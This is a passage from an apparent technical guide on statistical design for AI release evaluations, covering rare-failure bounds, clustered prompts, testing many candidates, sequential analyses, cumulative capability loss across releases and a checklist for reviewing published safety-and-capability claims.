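A prior based on earlier releases can change the verdict in the other direction. Suppose capability changes in past candidates averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combining this prior with the measured loss of 1.2 points gives an estimated loss of 0.8 points and a 99.5% probability that the true loss is within the margin. The candidate would then pass even with a threshold of 97.5%.

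The drawback is a higher false-pass rate for unusually bad candidates. With this prior and threshold, a candidate that truly loses 3 points of capability and is far above the safety limit would pass about 15% of the time. The intersection-union test limits that rate to 2.5%, regardless of what earlier candidates were like. The Bayesian rule instead limits the share of passing candidates that truly fail a criterion to 2.5%, provided the prior is correct.

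The Bayesian guarantee is weakest when a new training method makes the candidate unlike its predecessors, which is also when the developer most needs the evaluation. A developer that wants a fixed limit on false passes should use the intersection-union test for the verdict. It can also report the joint probability, together with the prior it used and the result under a flat prior.

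## Safety criteria based on rare failures

In the constructed example, the two models' safety scores differ on 15% of prompts, but on many real safety tests both models being compared behave well almost every time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives a rate of 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated.

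Suppose instead that the current model acts unsafely on 1% of prompts and the candidate on 0.5%. With 1,430 prompts, the current model would fail about 14 times and the candidate about 7. Methods that work well for averages can be badly wrong with so few failures.

### Why the usual standard errors break down

If neither model fails on any prompt, every paired difference is zero, and so is the standard error. The ordinary bootstrap and t-based intervals then both shrink to [0, 0], as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. The candidate fails a superiority test, because its lower bound is not above zero, but passes a non-inferiority test with any margin, however few prompts the developer ran. For example, if the current model almost never fails and the candidate truly fails on 2% of prompts, 100 independent prompts will produce no failures about 13% of the time. The candidate would then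 pass with a 1-point margin, even though it is about 2 points worse.

An exact calculation avoids this. If the candidate did worse on none of 1,000 independent prompts, the developer can conclude at the 2.5% level that it does worse on less than 0.37% of the prompt population, and therefore that the true loss is smaller than 0.37 points.

A normal upper bound can also mislead when there are only a few failures. Suppose the candidate's failure rate must be below 0.5%, and the analyst calculates the bound from 1,000 independent prompts. The bound is below 0.5% whenever the candidate fails at most twice. A candidate whose true failure rate is exactly 0.5% therefore wrongly passes 12% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%, because a count that is low by chance reduces both the estimate and its standard error.

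The estimated ICC is just as fragile. With four failures in 100 scenarios of 10 prompts, the ANOVA estimate is about zero if the failures are in four different scenarios, 0.05 if only two share a scenario, and 0.33 if all four do. With a single failure the estimate is always zero, and with none it is undefined.

### Simulations of small evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often standard intervals contain the true score. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.

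With 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short of its intended coverage. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior and the Wilson interval both came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the measured one. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues found it wider than necessary.

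The Wilson interval keeps a sensible width when the observed failure rate is at or near 0% or 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, uses it because the normal interval has zero width for 180 failures in 180 prompts. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 97.9% to 100%.

The 92.5% figure is too optimistic for safety tests because few of the simulated models had success rates near 100%. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test with 100 independent prompts has no failures 37% of the time. In those cases the ordinary interval has zero width and misses the true rate, so its overall coverage is only about 63%.

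Bowyer and colleagues modelled clustered questions by giving each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. In small data sets, only a Bayesian model with the same structure gave intervals with the right coverage; ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. To compute a 95% interval, they drew 10,000 pairs of values for the overall rate and the amount of scatter, and weighted each pair by how well it predicted the number of successes in every cluster. They then resampled the pairs using those weights and took the middle 95% of the overall rates.

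Developers should change the prior before using this model. The prior treats an ICC of 0.5 as typical and gives an ICC below 0.10 a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so only one or two of the 10,000 draws would have an ICC that low. The simulation also favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated clusters followed the same prior as the analysis. The checks with fixed success rates did not include failure rates below 5%.

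They also recommend a Bayesian model for paired comparisons. It estimates the two AI models' success rates and the correlation between their answers, but treats questions as independent. A release evaluation would need a version that accounts for the clustering of prompts within scenarios.

### The cost of proving an improvement

Suppose the two models never fail on the same prompt. The candidate then does better on 1% of prompts and worse on 0.5%, and the variance of the paired difference is 0.015 − 0.005² = 0.014975. The usual formula gives

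7.85 × 0.014975 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700 independent prompts

for 80% power. With 10 prompts per scenario and an ICC of 0.10, this becomes 894 scenarios.

Pairing doesn't help here. Kaur calculates that two separate samples would need 4,670 prompts for each model at the same significance level. If the candidate instead fixes half of the current model's failures and adds no new ones, a paired comparison needs about 1,560 prompts. Results from earlier releases can give a rough idea of how much the two models' failures will overlap.

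When the current and new models never fail on the same prompt, detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 47 ÷ (current rate) independent prompts. A developer starting from Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 0.22% would need about 21,400 prompts.

For the final test, an exact sign test is safer than a normal approximation when only a few results differ. It counts the prompts on which just one model fails and gives the probability that tosses of a fair coin would favour the candidate at least as strongly. The candidate needs at least six improvements to pass at the 2.5% level. Six improvements and no deteriorations give a p-value of 1/64, or 1.6%.

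When prompts are clustered by scenario, the test must flip the signs of all the differences within a scenario together, as the wild cluster bootstrap does. Scenarios with no net difference do not affect the test, so the candidate must improve in at least six scenarios, even if the suite contains 1,000.

### Setting an absolute limit

A developer can instead require the candidate's own failure rate to be below a fixed limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

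upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, zero failures in 1,000 independent prompts give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At the 2.5% level used for the other criteria, the bound is 0.37%.

Allowing no failures would block many good candidates. To show at the 2.5% significance level that the failure rate is below 0.5%, a developer needs 736 prompts without a failure, but a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail at least one of those prompts 52% of the time. With 1,450 prompts, the developer can allow up to two failures and still meet the same standard, and the same candidate passes 82% of the time.

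Showing that a candidate's failure rate is below an absolute limit often takes less testing than showing that it improves on the current model. If the candidate's true failure rate is 0.5%, the developer needs about 2,500 independent prompts for an 80% chance of demonstrating a rate below 1%, and doesn't have to run the current model. However, the candidate could pass while being worse than the current model. If the current model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a candidate that fails on 0.3% is well below the 1% limit but fails three times as often as the current model.

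Clustering weakens the bound that zero failures place on the failure rate. With 1,000 prompts in 100 scenarios and an ICC of 0.10, the effective sample size is 526, and the bound is roughly 3 ÷ 526, or about 0.6%. If the prompts in each scenario either all fail or all succeed, there are only 100 independent cases, and zero failures give a bound of about 3% on the share of failing scenarios.

### The beta-binomial model

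The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which covers values between 0 and 1. Prompts within a scenario then fail independently at that rate. The average failure rate is a ÷ (a + b), and the ICC is 1 ÷ (a + b + 1).

The probability of k failures in a scenario of m prompts is

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k of m prompts) × B(k + a, m − k + b) ÷ B(a, b),

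where B is the beta function. For zero failures this simplifies to

P(0) = [b ÷ (a + b)] × [(b + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1) ÷ (a + b + m − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next prompt is safe given that all the earlier ones were. The factors rise because every safe result makes it more likely that the scenario has a low failure rate.

After zero failures in 100 scenarios, the upper bound is the average failure rate at which P(0)¹⁰⁰ equals 5%, with the ICC held fixed. The table compares this bound with the one from the effective-sample-size shortcut, for scenarios of 10 prompts each.

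| ICC | 95% bound from the shortcut | 95% bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.10 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 0.30 | 1.10% | 0.69% |
| 0.50 | 1.63% | 1.02% |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The shortcut is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while this bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. With an ICC of 0.10, ten prompts in a scenario are equivalent to 5.3 independent prompts for the variance and about 7 for the chance of seeing no failures.

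Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of prompts, alongside one from a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations. The estimating equations don't help when there are no failures, because their standard error is then zero.

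The ICC matters more than the choice between the two columns. The developer cannot estimate it from a result with no failures, so has to use other data, as Qiu did with pilots. Weaker earlier models may have failed often enough on the same scenarios to provide an estimate. But rare failures may cluster differently from common ones, so the developer should calculate the bound for the highest plausible ICC.

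If some prompts did fail, the analyst can estimate a and b from the counts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes two methods that use repeated attempts on each prompt. The first estimates each prompt's failure rate and then fits a beta distribution to those estimates. This doesn't work when failures are rare, because it takes the logarithm of the estimates, which are mostly zero. The second fits a beta-binomial distribution directly to the counts, which can include zeros.

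The beta-binomial model can still be wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used it to estimate how often language-model judges accept incorrect answers. Intervals that treated repeated ratings as independent missed the rate from human labels in all 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals contained that rate in 19 of the 21 settings with easier questions, but in only 12 of the 21 with harder ones.

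### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, and calculates how much more likely a result with no failures is under the lower rate. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, such a result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

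Kaur concludes that public safety benchmarks are large enough to provide useful evidence about failures that occur on 1% of prompts, but far too small for failures that occur on 0.01%.

One observed failure can be evidence of safety, depending on which failure rates are being compared. With 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% should produce about five failures and a rate of 0.5% about three, so seeing only one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, a single failure is more likely at the higher rate, but only about 1.5 times as likely.

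These ratios compare two exact rates. Strong evidence for 0.5% over 1% doesn't show that 0.5% is safe enough. Kaur's calculations also assume that prompts are independent, and they apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. Without some link between those prompts and real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release.

Kaur extends the argument to red-teaming campaigns, in which testers adapt each prompt to the model's previous answers. Such a campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts. Suppose testers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If testers succeed against 85% of acceptable models rather than 10%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the attack success rate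 alone, so it should also run the campaign on models whose weaknesses it already knows.

### Failures per prompt and per response

The 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reports a test with 328 held-out prompts. On four of them, the evaluators judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur's exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%.

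The evaluators sampled 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but the card does not report how many were worse than the refusal. If one such response was enough to count a prompt, then between 4 and 20 responses were worse, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one of the four counted prompts caused problems in about half of its responses, so failures did cluster within prompts.

Users receive individual responses, so the failure rate per response is usually more relevant to them than the share of prompts with at least one failure. That share also depends on how many responses the developer samples per prompt. If 0.5% of responses fail and each prompt is sampled five times, about 2.5% of prompts will have at least one failure if failures are independent, but only 0.5% will if the same prompts fail every time. A release rule should specify which rate it limits and how many responses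 each prompt receives.

Kaur's interval treats the 328 prompts as independent. If many of them came from a few templates, it would be too narrow.

### Prompts selected for difficulty

Developers can get more failures by using harder prompts. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes its standard test of disallowed content as too saturated to show small changes in safety, and introduces a harder set called Production Benchmarks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that these benchmarks focus on cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and that error rates on them do not represent average use.

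Harder prompts can greatly reduce the sample size needed. If the current model fails on 20% of them and the candidate on 10%, and they never fail on the same prompt, reaching 80% power takes 228 independent prompts instead of 4,700.

If hard prompts make up 5% of ordinary use, this 10-point gain amounts to only half a point overall. The developer still has to check that the candidate hasn't introduced failures on easy prompts. Even if 1,000 independent easy prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on easy prompts could still be 0.3%, which would cancel more than half of the overall gain.

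Selecting prompts on which the current model failed can also make a candidate look better than the current model when it isn't. Suppose the current model fails 30% of the time on each of a group of prompts, and the developer runs it once on each prompt and keeps only the prompts on which it failed. An identical candidate would fail on about 30% of the selected prompts, compared with 100% in the original run. Comparing the candidate with a new run of the current model on the selected prompts removes this error.

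A second bias can remain after the rerun. If the candidate has lost some of the current model's weaknesses but gained an equal number of new ones, a suite built from the old weaknesses will make it look safer. Choosing prompts that caused failures in several models reduces this bias, as does writing new hard prompts without looking at either model's results.

### When one rare criterion sets the sample size

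In the constructed example, 143 scenarios give 80% joint power. If the safety criterion instead requires proof that failures have fallen from 1% to 0.5%, its power with 143 scenarios is only about 20%, and the joint power is about 17%. Raising the joint power to 80% takes 894 scenarios. At that size, a candidate with no true loss almost always passes the capability criterion, so the safety criterion alone determines the sample size. At the earlier prices of $100 per scenario and $10 per prompt, the cost rises from $28,600 to $178,800.

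Developers can instead score the severity of each response from 0 to 100. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20 and the expected improvement is 2 points, the safety criterion needs about 150 scenarios with the same ICC. But average severity can hide an increase in severe failures. Suppose mild problems, each scored 10, fall from 30% of responses to 5%, while severe ones, each scored 100, rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. Average severity falls by 2.3 points even though severe failures triple. Developers who use severity scores should add a separate limit on severe failures.

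Testing against an absolute limit of 1% would require roughly 475 scenarios if the candidate's true failure rate is 0.5%. An absolute limit is reasonable if the developer can say what failure rate is acceptable and doesn't need to claim an improvement over the current model.

The developer can also build a separate, larger suite for rare failures. For 80% joint power, the developer would need about 1,020 safety scenarios and 200 capability scenarios, or about 1,220 in total, compared with 894 in a shared suite. Separate suites save money only if the safety scenarios are much cheaper, for example because they use single questions instead of simulated mailboxes. If each safety scenario cost $20 with all its prompts, the two suites would cost about $60,000.

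*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes extrapolation for failures too rare for any of these designs. The method estimates each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, then measures how quickly the highest chances rise as the number of prompts grows. In one application, it uses 1,000 prompts to predict the highest chances among 100,000. These forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of prompts and do not guarantee a 2.5% false-pass rate. A developer could investigate further after a high forecast, but should not accept a low one in place of a test against the limit.

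## Testing many candidates and successive releases

The intersection-union test limits the false-pass rate to 2.5% for one candidate that the developer tests once. But a training run can produce dozens of versions of a model, and the developer may test all of them. If 40 are unacceptable and each independently has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ = 64%.

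Versions from the same training run share many weaknesses and answer the same prompts, so their results are usually correlated. False passes then tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is below 64%. The expected number of false passes is still 40 × 0.025 = 1.

A Bonferroni correction would test each of the 40 candidates at the 0.0625% level, so each lower bound would be 3.23 standard errors below the measured value. With 143 scenarios, the joint power for the good candidate in the constructed example would fall from 80% to about 26%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 280 scenarios. Choosing one candidate with a smaller suite and then testing only that one usually requires less testing.

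### Confirming the chosen candidate on new scenarios

The best score among several candidates is probably partly due to luck. Suppose ten candidates have no true safety gain and their measured gains have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.40 points. On average, the best of the ten will appear 2.2 points safer than the current model, and it will pass the safety test on the same prompts 22% of the time.

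To avoid this bias, the developer tests the chosen candidate once on scenarios that played no part in the choice. New prompts from the old scenarios are not enough. If the chosen candidate did well partly because the suite contained scenarios that suited it, it will tend to do well on further prompts from them too. With 10 old and 10 new prompts per scenario and an ICC of 0.10, the correlation between the old and new average differences is

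0.10 ÷ [(1 + 9 × 0.10) ÷ 10] = 0.53.

About half of the apparent gain from selection therefore carries over to the new prompts.

| Prompts in the final safety test | Chance that the chosen candidate falsely passes |
|---|---|
| The prompts used to choose it | 22% |
| New prompts from the same scenarios | About 10% |
| Prompts from new scenarios | 2.5% |

If a candidate fails and the developer retrains it in response to the results, the next version also needs different scenarios, because the confirmation suite is no longer new. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, control errors over a series of updates by testing each one only on data collected after the manufacturer proposes it.

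### How many correlated tests a candidate should pass

Even with a low false-pass rate, most passes can be false if acceptable candidates are rare. Suppose there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. If unacceptable candidates pass 2.5% of the time and acceptable ones pass 80% of the time, there are on average 2.5 false passes for every 0.8 correct ones, so only 24% of passes are correct. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calls this percentage the precision of the release rule and calculates how many tests a rule needs to reach a target precision.

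In Pollanen's model, every test is a noisy measurement of the same requirement. An unacceptable candidate passes any given test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one fails it 5% of the time. A candidate's score on each test is

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × separate part.

A candidate's score on each test has a shared part, which is the same for all its tests, and a separate part, which differs from test to test. The candidate passes a test if its score exceeds a threshold. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between scores on different tests among candidates of the same kind. When ρ is high, a flaw that one test fails to detect is likely to go undetected by the others.

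The table shows how many tests are needed for 99% precision if a candidate must pass all of them and the pool contains 1,000 unacceptable candidates and 10 acceptable ones.

| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The first row is easy to check. An unacceptable candidate passes all eight independent tests with probability 0.3⁸, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95⁸. The first probability is about one ten-thousandth of the second, a ratio just low enough when unacceptable candidates are 100 times as common.

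Pollanen proves that requiring more passes always raises precision if the latent correlation is the same for acceptable and unacceptable candidates. The main step is to show that the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable candidates increases with the number of tests passed. Raising the requirement from r passes to r + 1 excludes the candidates with exactly r passes, which have the lowest ratio of those that qualified, so the ratio among the remaining candidates rises.

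If candidates must pass every test, a long enough suite can reach any precision below 100%, but the share of acceptable candidates that pass falls towards zero as the suite grows. Pollanen therefore recommends the most lenient rule that reaches the target precision. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes reaches 99% precision and keeps nearly every acceptable candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36%. If the tests have a latent correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives a precision of only 86%.

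These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in real release tests, and they are sensitive to the correlation. In Pollanen's example of 500 model versions and 12 tests that must all pass, precision is 94% at a correlation of 0.2 and 62% at 0.4. To estimate the correlation, a developer needs many candidates that it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable. It can't use correlations between ordinary benchmark scores instead, because those also reflect differences in overall quality between models.

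A rule that requires a candidate to pass r out of k tests is appropriate when the tests are noisy measures of the same requirement, such as five suites that measure whether an agent deletes files without permission. As Pollanen also points out, the rule doesn't suit requirements that are each mandatory, so a candidate in the constructed example must still pass on both safety and capability.

Some claims do involve separate requirements that need not all hold, for example that a candidate has improved on at least three of five benchmarks. Testing each benchmark at 2.5% is then too lenient. A candidate that has truly improved on two may pass those almost every time, and it needs only one false positive among the other three, which can happen up to 7.5% of the time. To limit false claims to 2.5%, the developer can test each benchmark at

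2.5% ÷ (k − r + 1).

If three of five tests must pass, this is 0.83%. The formula gives the full 2.5% when all the tests must pass and the Bonferroni correction when one pass is enough.

### Adding scenarios after an unresolved result

In the earlier analysis of 143 scenarios, the candidate's capability result was unresolved, with a measured loss of 1.2 points and a lower bound of −3.2. If the developer ran another 143 scenarios and recalculated the bound from all 286, a candidate exactly at the capability limit would have two chances to pass, and its false-pass rate would rise from 2.5% to about 4.2%. The rate would be about 7% with five equally spaced analyses of the growing data and nearly 10% with ten, and with unlimited analyses the candidate would eventually pass.

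A single additional look raises the false-pass rate more if the developer chooses the number of extra scenarios after seeing the scores. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* calculates the worst case for clinical trials, in which the second-stage sample size is always the one that makes a false positive most likely given the data so far. By the same calculation, a developer testing one criterion at the 2.5% level could have a false-pass rate of up to 6.2%.

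Group-sequential methods avoid this problem by fixing the timing of the looks in advance and using stricter thresholds to keep the total false-pass rate at 2.5%. The table compares two common versions for the good candidate in the constructed example, with looks after 73 and 146 scenarios. Each threshold is the number of standard errors by which every measured value must exceed its limit.

| Method | First threshold | Final threshold | Passes at first look | Passes by the end |
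|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | None | 1.96 | – | 81% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 10% | 81% |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 31% | 75% |

The O'Brien–Fleming version loses almost no power but rarely stops early. The *Grand SLAM study protocol*, for a melanoma trial with two co-primary non-inferiority criteria, uses this approach with an overall level of 5%. It assigns 0.5% to an interim analysis after about two-thirds of patients have enrolled and 4.5% to the final analysis.

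Anytime-valid methods let the developer look at the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, for example, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, but these intervals are wider than ordinary ones. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a test of fixed size. If the same factor applied to the constructed example, the developer would need about 307 scenarios instead of 143. Group-sequential methods are therefore better if the developer can plan its looks in advance.

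If the plan allowed only one test, the developer can still run a second evaluation using only new scenarios. A candidate at one limit and far above the other then has a 4.9% chance of passing at least one of the two evaluations. A developer that expects to want a second attempt can divide the 2.5% beforehand, for example into 1% for the first evaluation and 1.5% for the second.

### Interim looks with several criteria and clustered prompts

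Because the candidate must pass every criterion, each criterion can use the full 2.5% across its looks, as it can in a single evaluation.

*Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* (Schüler, Kieser and Rauch, 2017) describes a two-stage trial with one superiority criterion and one non-inferiority criterion, as in the constructed example. The treatment passes early only if both results cross their thresholds at the same look. *Sample size determination in group-sequential clinical trials with two co-primary endpoints* (Asakura, Hamasaki and colleagues, 2014) also considers letting the two criteria succeed at different looks. Feng and colleagues note that requiring success at the same look is more robust to changes over time and reduces power only modestly. For a release decision, this requirement also prevents the developer from relying on an early safety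 result that later scenarios contradict.

The trial by Schüler and colleagues also stops if either result looks too poor at the interim analysis. Stopping early for failure cannot raise the false-pass rate, but it can reject good candidates. If the developer stopped after 73 scenarios whenever the one-sided p-value for either criterion was above 0.2, it would reject the good candidate 14% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.5, so that the developer stops only if a measured value is on the wrong side of its limit, lowers that rate to about 2%. The 0.5 threshold would still stop a candidate with a true capability loss of 6 points about 98% of the time.

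With clustered prompts, each look should add complete new scenarios. Doubling the number of scenarios from 143 to 286 doubles the effective sample size. Adding ten more prompts to each of the original 143 scenarios takes the same number of runs but increases the effective sample size by only 31% for safety and 49% for capability.

The developer should run the scenarios in random order. If the suite starts with all the email tasks, an early look would give little evidence about payments. The developer should also look after a fixed number of completed scenarios, not when the scores seem favourable. The standard calculations, described in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, assume that the amount of information at each look does not depend on the results.

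### Small losses over successive releases

After a release, the candidate becomes the current model, and the developer compares the next candidate with it. If five successive releases were each 2.9 points worse than the last, capability would fall by 14.5 points, although every loss is within the 3-point margin. Clinical researchers call this biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

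If the developer tests one candidate per release, five losses of 2.9 points in a row are unlikely, because a candidate that much worse has only about a 3% chance of passing the capability test with 143 scenarios. Smaller losses are a more realistic danger, because a candidate that is 1 point worse passes about half the time, and five such releases would lose 5 points in total.

Feng and colleagues simulated a series of updates to diagnostic software. To be approved, an update had to be non-inferior, within a 5-point margin, on both sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and better on at least one. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. In another, the proposals improved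 for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average specificity of the last approved version. The results for sensitivity were similar.

| Version that each update must match | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |
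| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed specificity to fall by nearly 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing updates only with the original version prevented most of this decline. But in the second simulation, the software had improved so much that later versions could lose most of the improvement and still match the original. Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both simulations, although this policy also used stricter significance levels.

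In the constructed example, every candidate has to be safer than the current model, so safety can decline from one release to the next only through a false pass. Capability can decline slightly with each release, and the losses can add up. To limit this, the developer can add a fixed reference model, such as the most capable earlier release, and require the candidate to be within 3 points of both the reference and the current model. The extra comparison needs no correction for multiple testing because the candidate must pass both. Apart from false passes, no release can then be more than 3 points below the reference, however many releases there are. When a new release is demonstrably more capable than the reference, it becomes the new reference.

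A cumulative margin instead divides the permitted loss among future releases. Allowing 3 points over five releases gives each a margin of 0.6 points. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, 80% power on capability would take about 25 times as many scenarios, or more than 3,000 instead of 127. The developer could also add up the measured changes from five evaluations, but if each had a standard error of 1.01 points, the total would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Comparing the new release directly with the reference on the same prompts would give a standard error of about 1 point, or somewhat more if the older model tends to fail on different prompts.

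The fixed reference has two drawbacks. The developer must keep the old model available, and the rule gets harder to pass as successive releases use up the permitted loss. If the current model is already 2 points below the reference, an equally capable candidate will pass the comparison with the reference only about 17% of the time. The next candidate must regain some of the lost capability to have a good chance of passing.

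### Certifying an update with fewer labels

Every new evaluation needs new answers, and people or judges to label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the labelling by using the fact that two models score the same whenever they give the same answer. If an old and a new spam filter disagree on 0.5% of messages, the new one's accuracy can be at most 0.5 percentage points lower. The developer can estimate the disagreement rate without labels, and the update passes if the upper bound on that rate is below the permitted loss.

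If the models disagree more often, the developer labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each one by 1 divided by its chance of selection. That chance cannot depend on the correct answer. The developer uses the labels to update a confidence sequence and can stop as soon as the result is clear. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, this method needs roughly a tenth as many labels as labelling every input.

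Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models, mostly small classifiers, with a permitted loss of 1 point. Of the tests on acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. Where the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, tests needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input. The guarantee excludes open-ended answers that a judge must score, so it doesn't cover the agent in the constructed example. Two agents rarely take exactly the same steps or write the same message, so they would appear to disagree on almost every prompt.

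The method can also cover a series of releases by giving each one a smaller share of a fixed error budget. This limits the chance of certifying an update that loses more than the permitted amount compared with its predecessor. It does not rule out bio-creep, although Balachandran says it does. With a permitted loss of 3 points, five updates that each lose 2.9 points could all be correctly certified, for a total loss of 14.5 points.

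The guarantee may not hold for clustered prompts. Its proof assumes that the expected difference on the next input, given all the earlier ones, equals the overall average difference. This is true for independent inputs but not for successive prompts from one scenario, because their results are correlated.

Suppose a candidate gives the same answers as the current model except in 2% of scenarios, where it fails on every prompt and the current model succeeds. Its true loss is 2 points. A suite of 1,000 prompts in 20 scenarios would have a 67% chance of containing no disagreements. In that case, a bound that treats the prompts as independent would put the disagreement rate below 0.4%, leading evaluators to wrongly certify that the loss is under 1 point.

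The developer can restore the condition by drawing whole scenarios at random and treating each scenario's average difference as one observation. For the step without labels, the observation is the share of a scenario's prompts on which the models disagree. The 1,000 prompts then count as only 20 observations. If none of the 20 scenarios contains a disagreement, the developer can conclude at the 2.5% level only that fewer than about 17% of scenarios would contain one. That bound is far too weak to certify a loss below 1 point.

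## Judging a published claim that all criteria passed

Readers may see a claim in a paper or system card that a model is safer with no material loss of capability, or that a method matches a more resource-intensive one on every benchmark. They usually can't rerun the evaluation, but they can check whether the claim follows from the published design and numbers.

### A reviewer's procedure

1. Find the rule and when the authors fixed it. Without a rule written in advance, they might have announced success whichever criterion passed, so the false-pass rate is unknown.
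2. Find the margin for each claim of "no material loss" and the reason for choosing it. Without a margin, a non-significant loss could still be a large one.
3. Identify the sampling unit, such as a prompt, a scenario or a training run. Otherwise it is unclear whether the result should hold for new prompts, new scenarios or a newly trained model.
4. Count the clusters and note their sizes. If the paper omits them, 1,000 prompts could come from 100 scenarios or from five.
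5. Look for the ICC of the paired difference, or for both an ordinary and a clustered standard error, which together give the design effect. If neither is available, the reader can only calculate a range. With ten prompts per scenario, an ICC between 0 and 0.20 multiplies the ordinary standard error by 1 to 1.67.
6. Look for the planned joint power. A pass can be valid without it, but a failure could then mean either a bad candidate or a small evaluation.
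7. Read the lower bound for each criterion. If the authors report only "passed", nobody else can apply a stricter margin.
8. Count the candidates, versions and analyses they tried. Ten independent candidates, each exactly at one limit and far above the others, have a 22% chance of producing at least one false pass.
9. Check how the authors validated the grader. Without validation, an apparent gain may come from the grader's mistakes.

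### Whether there is a joint rule

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to list missing evidence before it answers a medical question. Four models answered the same 300 question variants with and without this prompt. According to a language-model judge, the prompt reduced the share of unsafe, overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. In 330 paired comparisons on complete cases, the share of correct diagnoses also fell, from 80.3% to 50.3%.

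The study plan named only the safety result as primary and set no margin for helpfulness. Afrasyab therefore makes no joint claim, and recommends evaluating safety and helpfulness together for each model. With the 3-point margin from the constructed example, Claude Opus 4.8 (7 points), Grok 4.3 (10 points) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (58 points) would fail on their measured helpfulness losses alone. GPT-5.5 lost only 2 points, but it would also fail, because its lower bound would be about −4.7 even with 100 pairs and no improvements to offset its losses.

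The pooled loss of 30 points doesn't describe any of these models well. The loss would be 19 points if each model had equal weight, so Gemini must account for at least 40% of the pairs.

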